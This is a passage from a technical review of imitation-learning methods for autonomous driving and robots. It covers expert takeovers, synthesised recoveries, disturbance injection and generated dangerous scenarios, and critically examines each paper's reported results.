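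Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator, allowing each 2,000 steps of expert involvement. On roads not used in training, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of runs, close to the expert's 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and behaviour cloning 33%. The 2,000 steps included time the expert spent only watching, so HG-DAgger learned from about 900 expert actions and AIM from about 1,900. Some of AIM's advantage probably comes from the extra examples.

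When Cai and colleagues removed temporal-difference learning, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from anticipating trouble. But the "expert" in these tests was a trained neural network, so the tests did not cover the boredom and late reactions that can affect a human expert.

Real supervisors do both. A safety driver who waits until the car is 22 metres from the queue records the same emergency stop as the distracted driver in the example. Imitating that takeover teaches the policy to brake hard at the last moment, but not what to do at 50 metres. Passing the score back to earlier steps helps because it marks them as bad, but the policy still needs better actions to imitate at those steps.

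### Pairing safe and unsafe versions of a takeover

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, tackled this problem for autonomous buses in China. They focused on the frames before each takeover because emergency manoeuvres may contaminate the later ones. They first replayed the recorded takeovers in simulation and kept the 756 cases in which the bus's planner consistently failed. This removes takeovers made for unrelated reasons, but it also removes intermittent failures.

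The software detects a takeover by looking for 30 frames of autonomous driving followed by 20 of manual driving, and the paper defines the takeover as the last of those 20. Taken literally, this definition puts 19 frames of manual driving in the "before" period, including the emergency manoeuvres that Yang and colleagues wanted to exclude.

They then made altered copies of each case. Safe copies shift the bus's position, heading or speed slightly, or remove vehicles that do not affect its path. Unsafe copies add a slow vehicle ahead, remove vehicles that matter, or push the bus towards a collision. A contrastive loss teaches the network to represent the original and the safe copy similarly, and the unsafe copy differently:

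loss = −log [ e^(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + e^(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal representations of the original, the safe copy and the unsafe copy, and sim is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the two similarities. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 when both copies are equally similar to the original. It falls to 0.18 when the similarities are 0.9 for the safe copy and 0.1 for the unsafe one.

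This loss separates scenes but does not train the policy to choose an action. The full objective therefore adds an imitation loss on the human's corrections for the original scenes and their safe copies, along with a penalty for straying too far from the previous policy. Yang and colleagues leave the unsafe copies out of the imitation loss because a human's response to the original scene may make no sense in the altered one.

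They tested the result in simulation on more than 2,500 scenarios from past takeovers:

| Policy | Overall score | Runs without a collision | Time-to-collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.56 | 94.61% | 42.87 | 41.08 |
| Retrained on the takeovers | 51.53 | 94.49% | 60.04 | 44.50 |
| Retrained with safe copies added | 51.23 | 94.05% | 60.72 | 37.74 |
| Full DTCCL method | 69.66 | 96.48% | 85.67 | 75.42 |

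The safe copies alone did not improve the overall score, and they reduced the share of runs in which the bus stayed on the drivable road from about 99% to 92%. The score rose only with the unsafe copies and the contrastive loss. Collisions fell by about a third, from 5.4% of runs to 3.5%, so most of the rise in the score reflects better progress and longer times to collision.

The abstract reports a 48.6% improvement over direct retraining, but the scores in the table work out to 35% over direct retraining and 56% over the original policy. The paper does not state whether the test scenarios exclude the 756 training cases. Even if they do, both sets come from takeovers on the buses' fixed routes, so the result is stronger evidence that the method fixes known trouble spots than that it handles new kinds of failure.

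### Finding the smallest correction

Another way to supply the missing action is to search for it. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with a model that uses a camera image and the car's recent movements to produce a path for the next four seconds. They ran it on its training scenes, simulated each path, and collected the ones that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area.

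For each failure, they looked for a replacement in a bank of paths that humans had driven in other scenes. They took the paths whose overall motion resembled the failed one, checked them closest first, and chose the first that would avoid a collision, stay on the road and keep a safe time to collision in the current scene. If the model drives straight into the queue, the closest safe path probably stays in the lane and brakes. The human in that scene might have changed lanes, which is also safe but would teach the model a different manoeuvre.

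Training then shows the model the scene and its failed path, and asks it to produce a short diagnosis followed by the corrected path. The loss is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | scene, failed path, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive pieces of the diagnosis and correction. The diagnosis comes from the simulator and states, for example, when the collision happens and which object the car hits. When the model drives, it sees only the scene and produces a path directly.

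On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in a simulator, the correction stage raised the overall score from 87.7 to 88.6 out of 100. Training on the same failures with the human driver's path as the target gave 88.2, even though the human paths scored slightly higher on average than the retrieved ones (95.8 against 95.4). This supports the idea that a target close to the model's own behaviour is easier to learn from. But the differences are all under one point, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the differences could partly be noise.

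A further stage of reinforcement learning brought the score to 91.7. Reinforcement learning without the correction stage reached 91.2, so the corrections added only half a point to the final result. But they made the policy more cautious. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.8 to 98.7, while the progress score fell from 88.8 to 87.2.

The search also leaves out some of the failures a developer would most like to fix. If it finds no safe path within its budget, the failure gets no correction. If the simulator cannot find the object the car hit in the camera image, Sun and colleagues discard the example, because the diagnosis would refer to something not visible to the model. Collisions with hidden pedestrians could easily be among the discarded examples.

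### Learning how bad an outcome would be

Near misses and corrections provide little information about how much worse a collision is than a late arrival. Crash reports are one source of this information, but most lack the sensor recordings that a driving policy needs. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used about 1,400 US crash reports as precedents for a language model, GPT-4o, that classifies driving actions. They rewrote each report from one driver's point of view and converted it, along with ordinary driving recordings, into a common format that describes the road, the vehicles and the action. Given a new scene and a proposed action, the system retrieves the most similar precedents, and GPT-4o uses them to classify the action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or reasonable.

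People labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and action, 425 in each category. The figures below show how many of the reasonable and unsafe actions the model identified correctly.

| Precedents available | Reasonable actions identified | Unsafe actions identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Patrikar and colleagues emphasise the rise from 24% to 53%, which means the model rejected fewer sensible actions. The missed unsafe actions in the last column matter more for safety. With crash reports available, the model missed half of the unsafe actions, or about 212 of 425, compared with about 119 when it had no precedents. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that the model treated the lack of a similar crash as a sign that an action was safe, and they expect a larger collection of reports to help. That is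 plausible for common crashes, but a rare type of failure may have no similar report. They did not train a driving policy, so the effect of such judgements on a policy is unknown.

Careful behaviour is another source of training targets. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A person avoiding a puddle and a person avoiding a cliff edge may take the same path, so an observer can't tell from the path alone which would be worse to fall into.

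People usually take more care near a cliff, and how much care they take indicates how bad they think a fall would be. In Hanslope and Aitchison's simulated grid, a player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and each extra level of care carries a fixed penalty k. Suppose that any slip leads to a fall with penalty D. Raising c from 8 to 9 reduces the chance of a slip by 1/512, which is worthwhile only if D is more than 512k. Stopping at 9 implies that D is less than 1,024k, so the choice of 9 determines D to within a factor of two.

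Human players do not always choose the best action, so for their games Hanslope and Aitchison use a loss that grows when the inferred rewards make another action look better than the ones the player tended to choose. Their comparison method, which ignored care, greatly underestimated the penalty for falling even after 10,000 simulated games. When they included care, 100 games played by a computer expert were enough to recover the penalty's severity. Ten games played by one of the researchers also showed that the penalty was severe, though the estimates varied considerably.

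This is a small test in a world of 24 squares, where players state their level of care. On a road, engineers would have to infer it from drivers' behaviour, and Hanslope and Aitchison suggest the speed of people's actions as a possible proxy. Near misses caused by distraction would also mislead the method, because a driver who coasts towards a queue while reading a message behaves as though a collision would hardly matter. Attentive drivers who pass the same hazards without incident would be a better source.

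### Lucky escapes

A near miss can look like a success to anyone who judges it by its outcome. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) showed this in people. Participants assessed a manager who made the same decisions in every case, but whose space mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They judged the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not, as if the near misses had shown that the danger was small.

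An automatic filter can make the same mistake. If engineers keep every drive that ends without a collision, the distracted driver's approach to the queue enters the dataset as expert driving. RefineDrive has a version of this weakness. Its corrections must have a safe time to collision, but its search for failures covers only paths that hit something or leave the road. The search therefore misses a path that passes within a few centimetres of a cyclist, although the later reinforcement learning does penalise such a path.

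One way to detect lucky escapes is to ask how easily a success could have turned into a failure. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define the criticality of a state as the most harm that a small error in the expert's action could do there:

C(s) = max over small δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a).

Here a is the expert's action, δ is an error within a fixed limit, and Q estimates how likely failure is afterwards. To learn Q, the method, SCRIM, trains an adversary that tries to make a robot fail by adding small errors to its actions. If the chance of failure is 10% after the expert's exact action and 70% after the worst small error, the criticality is roughly 0.6.

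In the queue example, criticality should be low at 52 metres, where the car can make up for weak braking by braking harder a moment later. At 22.5 metres there is so little room left that if the car braked just 0.3 m/s² too gently all the way, it would hit the queue.

Ciftci and colleagues tested the measure on robot arms. They repeated behaviour cloning with more weight on critical states, which raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Cube stacking improved from 68% to 91% and hammering from 61% to 83%, but peg insertion barely changed, going from 26% to 25%. On a real arm, successes in 25 attempts rose from 14 to 19 for stacking cubes, a difference that could easily be chance, and from 14 to 22 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook.

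A demonstration's average criticality can also flag fragile successes. Ciftci and colleagues show two successful demonstrations, a high-scoring one in which a cube barely balances on the edge of its support and a low-scoring one in which the cube sits in the centre. These two examples illustrate the idea but don't establish how reliably the score identifies fragile successes.

The adversary has to cause failures to learn, which does little harm with cubes but restricts the method to simulation for driving. The score shows where precision matters, but it doesn't measure whether the recorded action was right. Putting more weight on a critical frame with a bad label would make the policy worse, so engineers would have to mask or relabel the run-up first. The method also can't supply a recovery that no demonstration contains.

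### Learning the cue instead of the cause

Even with a perfect target, a policy can learn to produce it from the wrong cues. In the queue recording, the driver's action changes only once, when she starts to brake. A policy that receives the car's recent motion as input could repeat whatever the car was doing a tenth of a second earlier and be roughly right in 53 of the 54 frames. Its average error would be small, so it would do very well in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test it would never start braking, because it has learned that a slowing car keeps slowing but hasn't learned to brake for a queue. This problem is often called causal confusion.

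Masking the run-up to a near miss can make this problem worse, because the remaining frames may all show a car that is already braking. The recording then no longer contains the moment when the driver responded to the queue. Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping the first braking frame and giving it extra weight, or by relabelling earlier frames so that braking begins while the car is still moving steadily.

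Changing the suspected cause gives a more direct check. If engineers remove the queue from the scene, the policy should no longer brake, and if they remove a parked car on the other side of the road, its behavior should not change. DTCCL uses a similar contrast in training. It labels a copy of the scene safe when an irrelevant vehicle has been removed and unsafe when an important one has. But the unsafe label is questionable, because a road with no vehicle ahead is often safer than the original. The network may learn that the vehicle matters without learning how to respond to it.

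RefineDrive's diagnoses also point the model towards a cause by naming the object it hit. When Sun and colleagues removed the diagnoses but kept the corrected paths, the score after the correction stage fell from 88.6 to 88.3. The drop is consistent with the diagnoses helping, but it does not show that the model brakes because of the object.

Yang and colleagues describe a bus planner that drove towards a red light even though the bus had detected it, and that stopped correctly after retraining. The policy may have learned to obey the light, but takeovers cluster at particular places on a fixed route, so it could instead have learned to stop at that junction. Replaying the same scene with a green light would distinguish the two explanations.

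## Altering recorded trajectories to create recoveries

Recordings of good driving contain few recoveries, but engineers can create more by shifting the car's position in a recorded moment, for example half a metre to the left, and calculating the steering that would bring it back. The policy then trains on the shifted position paired with the corrective steering.

### Shifted road images

ALVINN, a neural network from around 1990, steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. It learned by imitating a human driver. Pomerleau noted in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

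His software therefore turned each image into 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off its heading. It labelled each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described a variant with sideways shifts only, seven each way in steps of 25 centimetres. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 mph, the network could steer at the van's top speed of 20 mph.

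The method suited an empty road at low speed. Shifting an image according to the geometry of the ground works for the road surface but distorts anything standing on the road, such as a parked car. The fixed aiming distance also becomes a problem at higher speeds. A van at 20 mph covers that distance in a fifth of the time it takes at 4 mph, so the same correction needs 25 times the sideways acceleration.

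### Checking that the car could follow the label

A short calculation can catch labels that demand too much. Suppose a car is d metres off its line and travelling parallel to it. It accelerates sideways at a constant rate for half of the available time T, then decelerates at the same rate for the other half. Each half covers d/2, so d/2 = ½a(T/2)², which gives

a = 4d/T².

| Time to return | Acceleration needed from 0.5 m | Acceleration needed from 1.25 m |
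|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

Passengers would hardly notice an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², but 8 m/s² uses nearly all the grip that ordinary tyres have on a dry road. Both returns from 0.5 metres start and end in the same place, so a check for collisions alone could pass both. A policy that copies the 8 m/s² return would respond to a small drift with an unsafe swerve.

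Limiting how sharply the path bends is not enough, because lateral acceleration on a curve of radius r is v²/r, which also depends on the speed v. At 15 m/s, the half-second return has a radius of about 28 metres and a lateral acceleration of about 8 m/s². A car turning at a junction at 5 m/s can follow the same curve with an acceleration of only 0.9 m/s². A curvature limit loose enough to allow the turn would therefore also allow the half-second return.

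It is safer to choose the acceleration limit a first and then calculate the shortest acceptable return from an offset d, which is T = 2√(d/a). With a limit of 2 m/s², a car 0.5 metres off its line needs at least one second. A higher limit makes sense when the alternative is hitting someone, but then the training example has to include the person, or the policy will learn to swerve on an empty road.

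### ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied the idea to city driving at Waymo. Even with about 26 million examples from 60 days of driving, plain imitation produced a policy that got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The network's input was a top-down drawing of the road with other road users shown as boxes, so the researchers could shift the car's recorded position without distorting a camera image.

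ChauffeurNet created recoveries by keeping the start and end of a recorded path and moving its midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis. It also turned the car's heading at that point by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the three points. It discarded paths that bent too sharply, which matters a great deal with such large angles, because a car doing 10 m/s at 60 degrees to its lane is moving sideways at almost 9 m/s. Altered examples got a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy would not learn to weave.

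They deliberately kept paths that hit another vehicle or left the road. To stop the policy from simply copying these, they added two losses:

collision loss = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

off-road loss = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

Here W and H are the drawing's width and height in pixels, and B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel. Obj is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere, and Road is 1 on the road and 0 off it. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of 50 pixels occupied by a parked car, those pixels add 15 to the first sum. Training reduces the sum by moving the predicted path away from the parked car. Another loss penalises any part of the predicted box that falls outside the intended path.

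The collision loss is of little use without the altered paths. The real recordings contained no collisions, so the loss is close to zero once the policy predicts roughly what the drivers did. But when an altered path clips a parked car, the imitation loss trains the policy to follow that path while the collision loss trains it to avoid the car. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this conflict through "imitation dropout", which switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

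They tested the ingredients in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario:

| Training method | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| Altered paths added | Collides about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
| Collision, road and other environment losses added | Collides about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
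| Imitation losses given half weight | Collides about half the time | Always recovers |
| Imitation dropout instead of half weight | Collides in 10% of runs | Always recovers |

Training on altered paths taught the policy to correct its own drift, at least at lower speeds, but did little to help it avoid the parked car. That required the extra losses and some freedom to ignore the demonstration. The tests were small. The 10% collision rate represents two collisions in 20 runs, and some runs began too fast for any driver to get past the car. Behind a slow car, the policy trained with imitation dropout tried to overtake in the two fastest variations and grazed the edge of the road. Halving the imitation weight worked better there.

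In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, plain imitation made smaller errors than the full method, although it drove much worse. Choosing a policy by that test would have meant choosing the wrong one.

The final policy drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning. The policy was sometimes too aggressive in new and rare situations. They thought these situations would need thorough exploration in simulation, which random half-metre shifts were unlikely to provide. Later researchers mostly kept altering demonstrations but looked for better ways to choose the alterations.

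### Disturbing the expert during the demonstration

An older alternative is to disturb the expert during the demonstration and record the correction. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carried them out. If a person steers straight and the noise sends the robot left, the person has to steer right to get back on course. The training data pair each situation with the command the expert intended, without the noise.

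The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained policy will make. DART collects some demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how its actions differ from the expert's:

Σ = average of (π(s) − a)(π(s) − a)ᵀ,

where π(s) is the policy's action in situation s and a is the expert's. With several controls, Σ is a matrix that also records which errors tend to occur together. DART scales Σ up to allow for the larger errors it expects when the policy acts alone, and draws noise of that size for the next demonstrations. If steering errors are typically 2 degrees, tripling Σ gives noise of about 3.5 degrees, because Σ measures squared errors.

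Laskey and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to push boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard to reach a bottle of mustard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts. DART succeeded in 79% when Σ was tripled and 72% when it was multiplied by six. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human supervisors, but with four people the gap between 72% and 79% could also be due to chance.

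The theory behind DART assumes that the noise does not affect the expert's behaviour. People take time to notice a disturbance, so their first commands after it may be wrong, and DART records those commands too. DART still has an advantage over DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy act during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

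Random noise mostly pushes the expert in harmless directions. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) instead pushes the expert towards danger, on the grounds that nobody knows the policy's errors in advance and the worst ones matter most. Its method for calculating the push becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) removed that limit in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* by using model predictive control, which simulates many possible futures and acts on the best.

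Their method, MPC-SafeGIL, scores each simulated future by how close the robot comes to an obstacle. In principle, finding the worst push means solving a game in which the controller tries to maximise that distance and the disturbance tries to minimise it. Qiu and colleagues argue that for many robots an easier calculation gives the same answer. It finds the safest control w\* under a limit reduced by the size of the push, D, and then pushes the other way:

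disturbance = −D · sign(w\*).

For a robot dog approaching a pillar, the software might simulate 500 command sequences over the next four seconds and combine the ten that keep the robot furthest from it. If the combined sequence turns left, the disturbance pushes right. The expert then has to correct from closer to the pillar than it would choose to go, and its correction goes into the training data. The software varies D at random up to a maximum, so the demonstrations include both mild and severe pushes.

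Policies for the robot dog collided in 37% of runs when the maximum push was 30% of the largest command, and in 19% when it was 70%. Qiu and colleagues warn that even stronger pushes would create states from which the robot cannot recover. The collision rate was still falling at 70%, and they give no rates above that, so the best setting is unclear.

They also trained policies for a simulated racing car and tested them on a track that was not in the training data. The policies drove an average of 26 metres before crashing or finishing the lap when trained with behaviour cloning, 49 metres with random Gaussian noise and 68 metres with MPC-SafeGIL. Random noise alone therefore gave more than half of MPC-SafeGIL's improvement over behaviour cloning. It gave no improvement with the robot dog, where choosing the direction of the disturbance mattered more.

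On a small real drone, MPC-SafeGIL completed 9 of 12 flights and behaviour cloning completed 3. The cloned policy backed away from obstacles correctly, but then kept flying backwards even when a gap opened in front of it. Its training data contained very little backward flight, so it had few examples of how to resume flying forwards.

### Altering the data or disturbing the expert

Altering a recording is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. Engineers can generate hundreds of versions of any near miss on file overnight. But a formula determines the correction, and the other road users still move as they did in the recording, even if the car's altered path leads straight into them.

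Disturbing the expert during a demonstration ensures that each recovery starts from a state that the vehicle, or a simulation of it, has reached. This makes impossible labels less likely, but it requires new demonstrations. Pushing a human driver towards a real cyclist would be too dangerous, so the more aggressive versions are limited to simulators and test tracks. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the experts were all computer programs.

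A programmed expert can give bad labels when it is far from its usual path. In the racing experiment, the expert steered toward the nearest point on a planned line, and its commands were erratic and overly aggressive when the car was far from that line. DAgger collected labels from the expert in those states and produced a worse policy than behaviour cloning. Labels from such an expert need the same feasibility check as labels from a formula.

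### Recombining rare manoeuvres

Random shifts can also produce driving unlike an expert's. Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024) criticise ChauffeurNet for this in *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, and build new paths from pieces of real ones.

The researchers cut recordings into three-second segments and used a neural network to compress each segment's speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn into a short summary. They then grouped similar summaries into clusters, such as lane changes or braking to match traffic. To create a new path, the software took the start and end points from one path in a cluster and the shape from another, which it rotated and scaled to fit. A cluster of 100 paths could give up to 9,900 new ones. The software kept a new path only if the two originals had similar positions and speeds and the new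 path didn't collide with any of the recorded traffic.

On hand-picked, difficult scenes of congested German motorways, the share of runs with a collision fell from 75.4% to 68.0%, and the share of successful runs rose from 23.4% to 31.0%. These figures average three training runs that varied by about five percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. At urban intersections, collisions fell from 40.3% to between 35.0% and 36.7%, depending on the clusters. Upsampling the rare motorway clusters without recombining them raised the collision rate to 86.5%.

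Mirkhani and colleagues propose several checks, including acceleration limits, but so far they have implemented only the collision check. This matters because scaling a path up by 20% over the same three seconds also raises its accelerations by 20%. The checks they propose would also reject near misses. Rejecting them is sensible for a system that should copy smooth driving, but it would remove the dangerous states from which a policy could learn to recover.

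### Learning from the other cars

A self-driving car waiting at a red light records little driving of its own worth imitating, while the cars around it may be turning, merging or avoiding one another. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) treat those drivers as extra experts. They choose a nearby vehicle, redraw the scene from that vehicle's position and use its path as the training target.

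They consider only vehicles that stay on the road, in view and within 50 metres, and favour those that turn most. The probability of choosing vehicle i is proportional to e^(hᵢ/τ), where hᵢ is the sum of the vehicle's changes of heading in radians. With τ = 0.5, a car that turns through 1.5 radians (86 degrees) is about 16 times as likely to be chosen as one that wanders by 0.1 radians in its lane. A very large τ makes all vehicles almost equally likely to be chosen.

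They added the selected paths to the training data of PLUTO, an existing planner, and tested it on difficult scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset. The table gives overall scores out of 100, with at most one extra vehicle per scene.

| Training scenes | No extra vehicles | Favouring turns (τ = 0.5) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
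| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

Sonmez and colleagues report gains of 7.1, 10.6 and 2.6 points, but they chose the best setting for each dataset size after seeing the test scores. Using the third column's setting for every dataset size gives gains of 1.7, 10.2 and 2.6 points. The collision score at 10,000 scenes also rose from 83.9 to 91.3, about the same as the score from training on 100,000 scenes without extra vehicles. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

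Favouring turns selects swerves and lane changes but misses drivers who brake hard in a straight line, which is how people usually respond to a queue. Some of the chosen drivers will also be careless, as Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge, and these drivers' mistakes need the same masking or relabelling as any other near miss. The recording car's sensors may have missed something the other driver saw. If that driver braked for a child hidden from the recording car, the policy learns to brake without a visible reason.

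### Dangers that small changes cannot add

In the earlier example of a distracted driver approaching a queue, engineers could move her car half a metre sideways or turn it a few degrees, but every version would still contain a stationary queue on a visible road. A thousand such copies could improve the policy's handling of queues while leaving it just as unprepared for a lorry shedding its load or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Recombining paths has the same limit, because it changes how the car moves but keeps the recorded traffic. Imitating other vehicles does add different events, but only ones that happened near a recording car.

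The drone's flights are some evidence that recoveries can carry over to a slightly different danger. It trained in simulation among cylinders and later avoided a person walking across its path, which the cloned policy failed to do. But its eight distance sensors would give similar readings for a person and a moving cylinder, and the correct response was the same. A failure that starts with an unfamiliar cue or needs a different manoeuvre is a much harder test. To create training examples for such failures, engineers have to change what happens around the vehicle as well as the vehicle's position.

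## Generating dangerous scenarios that were never recorded

Scenario generators change what happens around the vehicle, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in, sending a pedestrian into the road or producing a video of a crash. The generator's objective determines the kinds of danger a policy trains on.

### Rewarding traffic for near misses

One approach is to use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to endanger the policy's car. If they earn a reward for every collision, they may learn to box the car in from all sides, which leaves it no way out and nothing to learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, therefore rewarded the surrounding vehicles for getting close and penalised hard impacts. In simplified form, the reward at each step is

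reward = 10f − 1.5d − 0.01J − penalties for unusual speed and sharp turning,

where f is the number of frames in which they obstruct the car, d is their smallest distance from it, and J is the largest impulse of any collision.

These weights do not rule out light collisions. Two 1,500 kg cars that collide at a closing speed of 2 m/s and stay together exchange an impulse of 1,500 newton-seconds, which carries a penalty of 15 points if the simulator uses those units. Obstructing the car for two frames adds 20 points, so a light collision raises the score if it lets a vehicle stay in the way two frames longer.

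Training alternates between the surrounding vehicles and the policy, holding one fixed while the other learns. This is meant to keep the scenarios just beyond what the policy can already handle. On a straight highway in the CARLA simulator, collisions were milder than with surrounding vehicles trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This result does not show whether human drivers ever behave like the simulated vehicles.

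### Guiding a diffusion model through a cut-in

To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to recorded trajectories and the model learns to remove it. To generate a new trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible path remains. Guidance pushes the path towards danger at each step. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists a method of this kind that turns ordinary trajectories into safety-critical ones.

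Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the policy's car while travelling 8 m/s slower. To keep the example simple, let a single number stand for the whole trajectory: the gap g, in metres, when the car enters the lane. If recorded gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres, guidance favours gaps with a high value of

score = −wg − (g − 25)² / (2 × 8²).

The first term, weighted by w, is the danger score, which rises as the gap shrinks. The second is the realism term, which falls as the gap becomes less typical of the recordings.

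Suppose w is 0.2 and the model first proposes a gap of 20 metres. Shortening it by a metre raises the danger term by 0.2 and lowers the realism term by only 0.09, so the guidance moves the car closer. At 8 metres, shortening the gap by another metre would still raise the danger term by 0.2 but lower the realism term by 0.27, so the guidance moves the car back. The two terms balance at a gap of 25 − 64w, which is 12.2 metres.

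| Guidance strength w | Gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m | 3.1 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 18.6 m | 2.3 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 12.2 m | 1.5 s | 2.6 m/s² |
| 0.3 | 5.8 m | 0.7 s | 5.5 m/s² |
| 0.4 | None: the cars overlap | – | – |

Each increase in w shortens the gap by 6.4 metres, but the braking needed rises by more each time. A small change in one setting can therefore turn a useful near miss into an unavoidable crash.

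A real model adjusts many positions and speeds at once, and its random starting noise produces a range of gaps instead of a single one. Its estimate of what is realistic also becomes less reliable as the guidance gets stronger. In this example, fewer than 1% of recorded cut-ins have a gap below 5.8 metres, so the model was trained on very few examples of the behaviour the guidance steers it towards.

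### Choosing behaviour that resembles real crashes

In *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding), Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used crash footage as a standard of realism. They took 144 crashes from surveillance videos, leaving out unavoidable ones, and extracted the paths of 385 road users involved.

They then trained a network to represent each path as a point, so that behaviours with similar effects on safety lie close together. They first trained it on ordinary driving, labelling a manoeuvre unsafe if it made the situation more dangerous than it would have been had the driver simply carried on. Then they refined it using the crash footage.

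To generate a scenario, a separate model proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle. The software keeps the six that come closest to where the policy's car drove in earlier runs. From those six, it picks the path with the smallest average distance to its nearest neighbours among known unsafe behaviours. The chosen path is close enough to be dangerous and, if the network works well, similar to a mistake that real drivers make.

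RCG replaces the selection rule in two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL. CAT chooses the path for the other vehicle that comes closest to a collision, and SEAL also lets that vehicle react as the scene unfolds. In one scene, SEAL alone made the other vehicle drive straight into the policy's car, while SEAL with RCG produced a near-miss cut-in. RCG also brought the generated accelerations closer to those of recorded traffic. A measure of the difference fell from 0.160 to 0.117 for SEAL, but only from 0.291 to 0.281 for CAT.

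However, the network captures only limited information about safety. A simple classifier that used its points to sort behaviours into safe, neutral and unsafe was right 46.8% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for guessing.

### Reproducing traffic that seldom crashes

Adversarial generators deliberately make dangerous situations common. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced NeuralNDE in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* to reproduce real traffic instead, including how rarely such situations occur. Its main network learned by imitation from recordings of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and predicts how every vehicle will move next.

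By itself, that network produces far too many crashes because its training data contain so few dangerous moments. So whenever the software predicts a crash, it lets the crash happen with a probability that depends on the type of crash. Otherwise, a second network alters the vehicles' movements to keep them apart.

Yan and colleagues tuned these probabilities until the simulation matched police records. They started with one probability for all crashes and repeatedly multiplied it by the real crash rate divided by the simulated rate. For example, if a probability of 0.5 gave 5 crashes per 10,000 km and the real rate was 1.21, the next value would be 0.5 × 1.21/5 = 0.121. They then adjusted each crash type separately. If sideswipes made up 40% of simulated crashes but 20% of real ones, they would halve the sideswipe probability.

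In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This match mainly shows that the tuning worked. The near misses are a better test because the tuning did not target them. Distances below 10 metres and post-encroachment times both followed the recorded distributions closely, although the network was trained on data from the same roundabout.

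Traffic this realistic produces training examples slowly. At 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, collecting 1,000 crashes takes 8 million km of simulated driving. NeuralNDE may be more useful for estimating how often a scenario from another generator would occur. Those estimates may still be off for automated vehicles, because NeuralNDE was trained on traffic between human drivers, and Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around automated vehicles.

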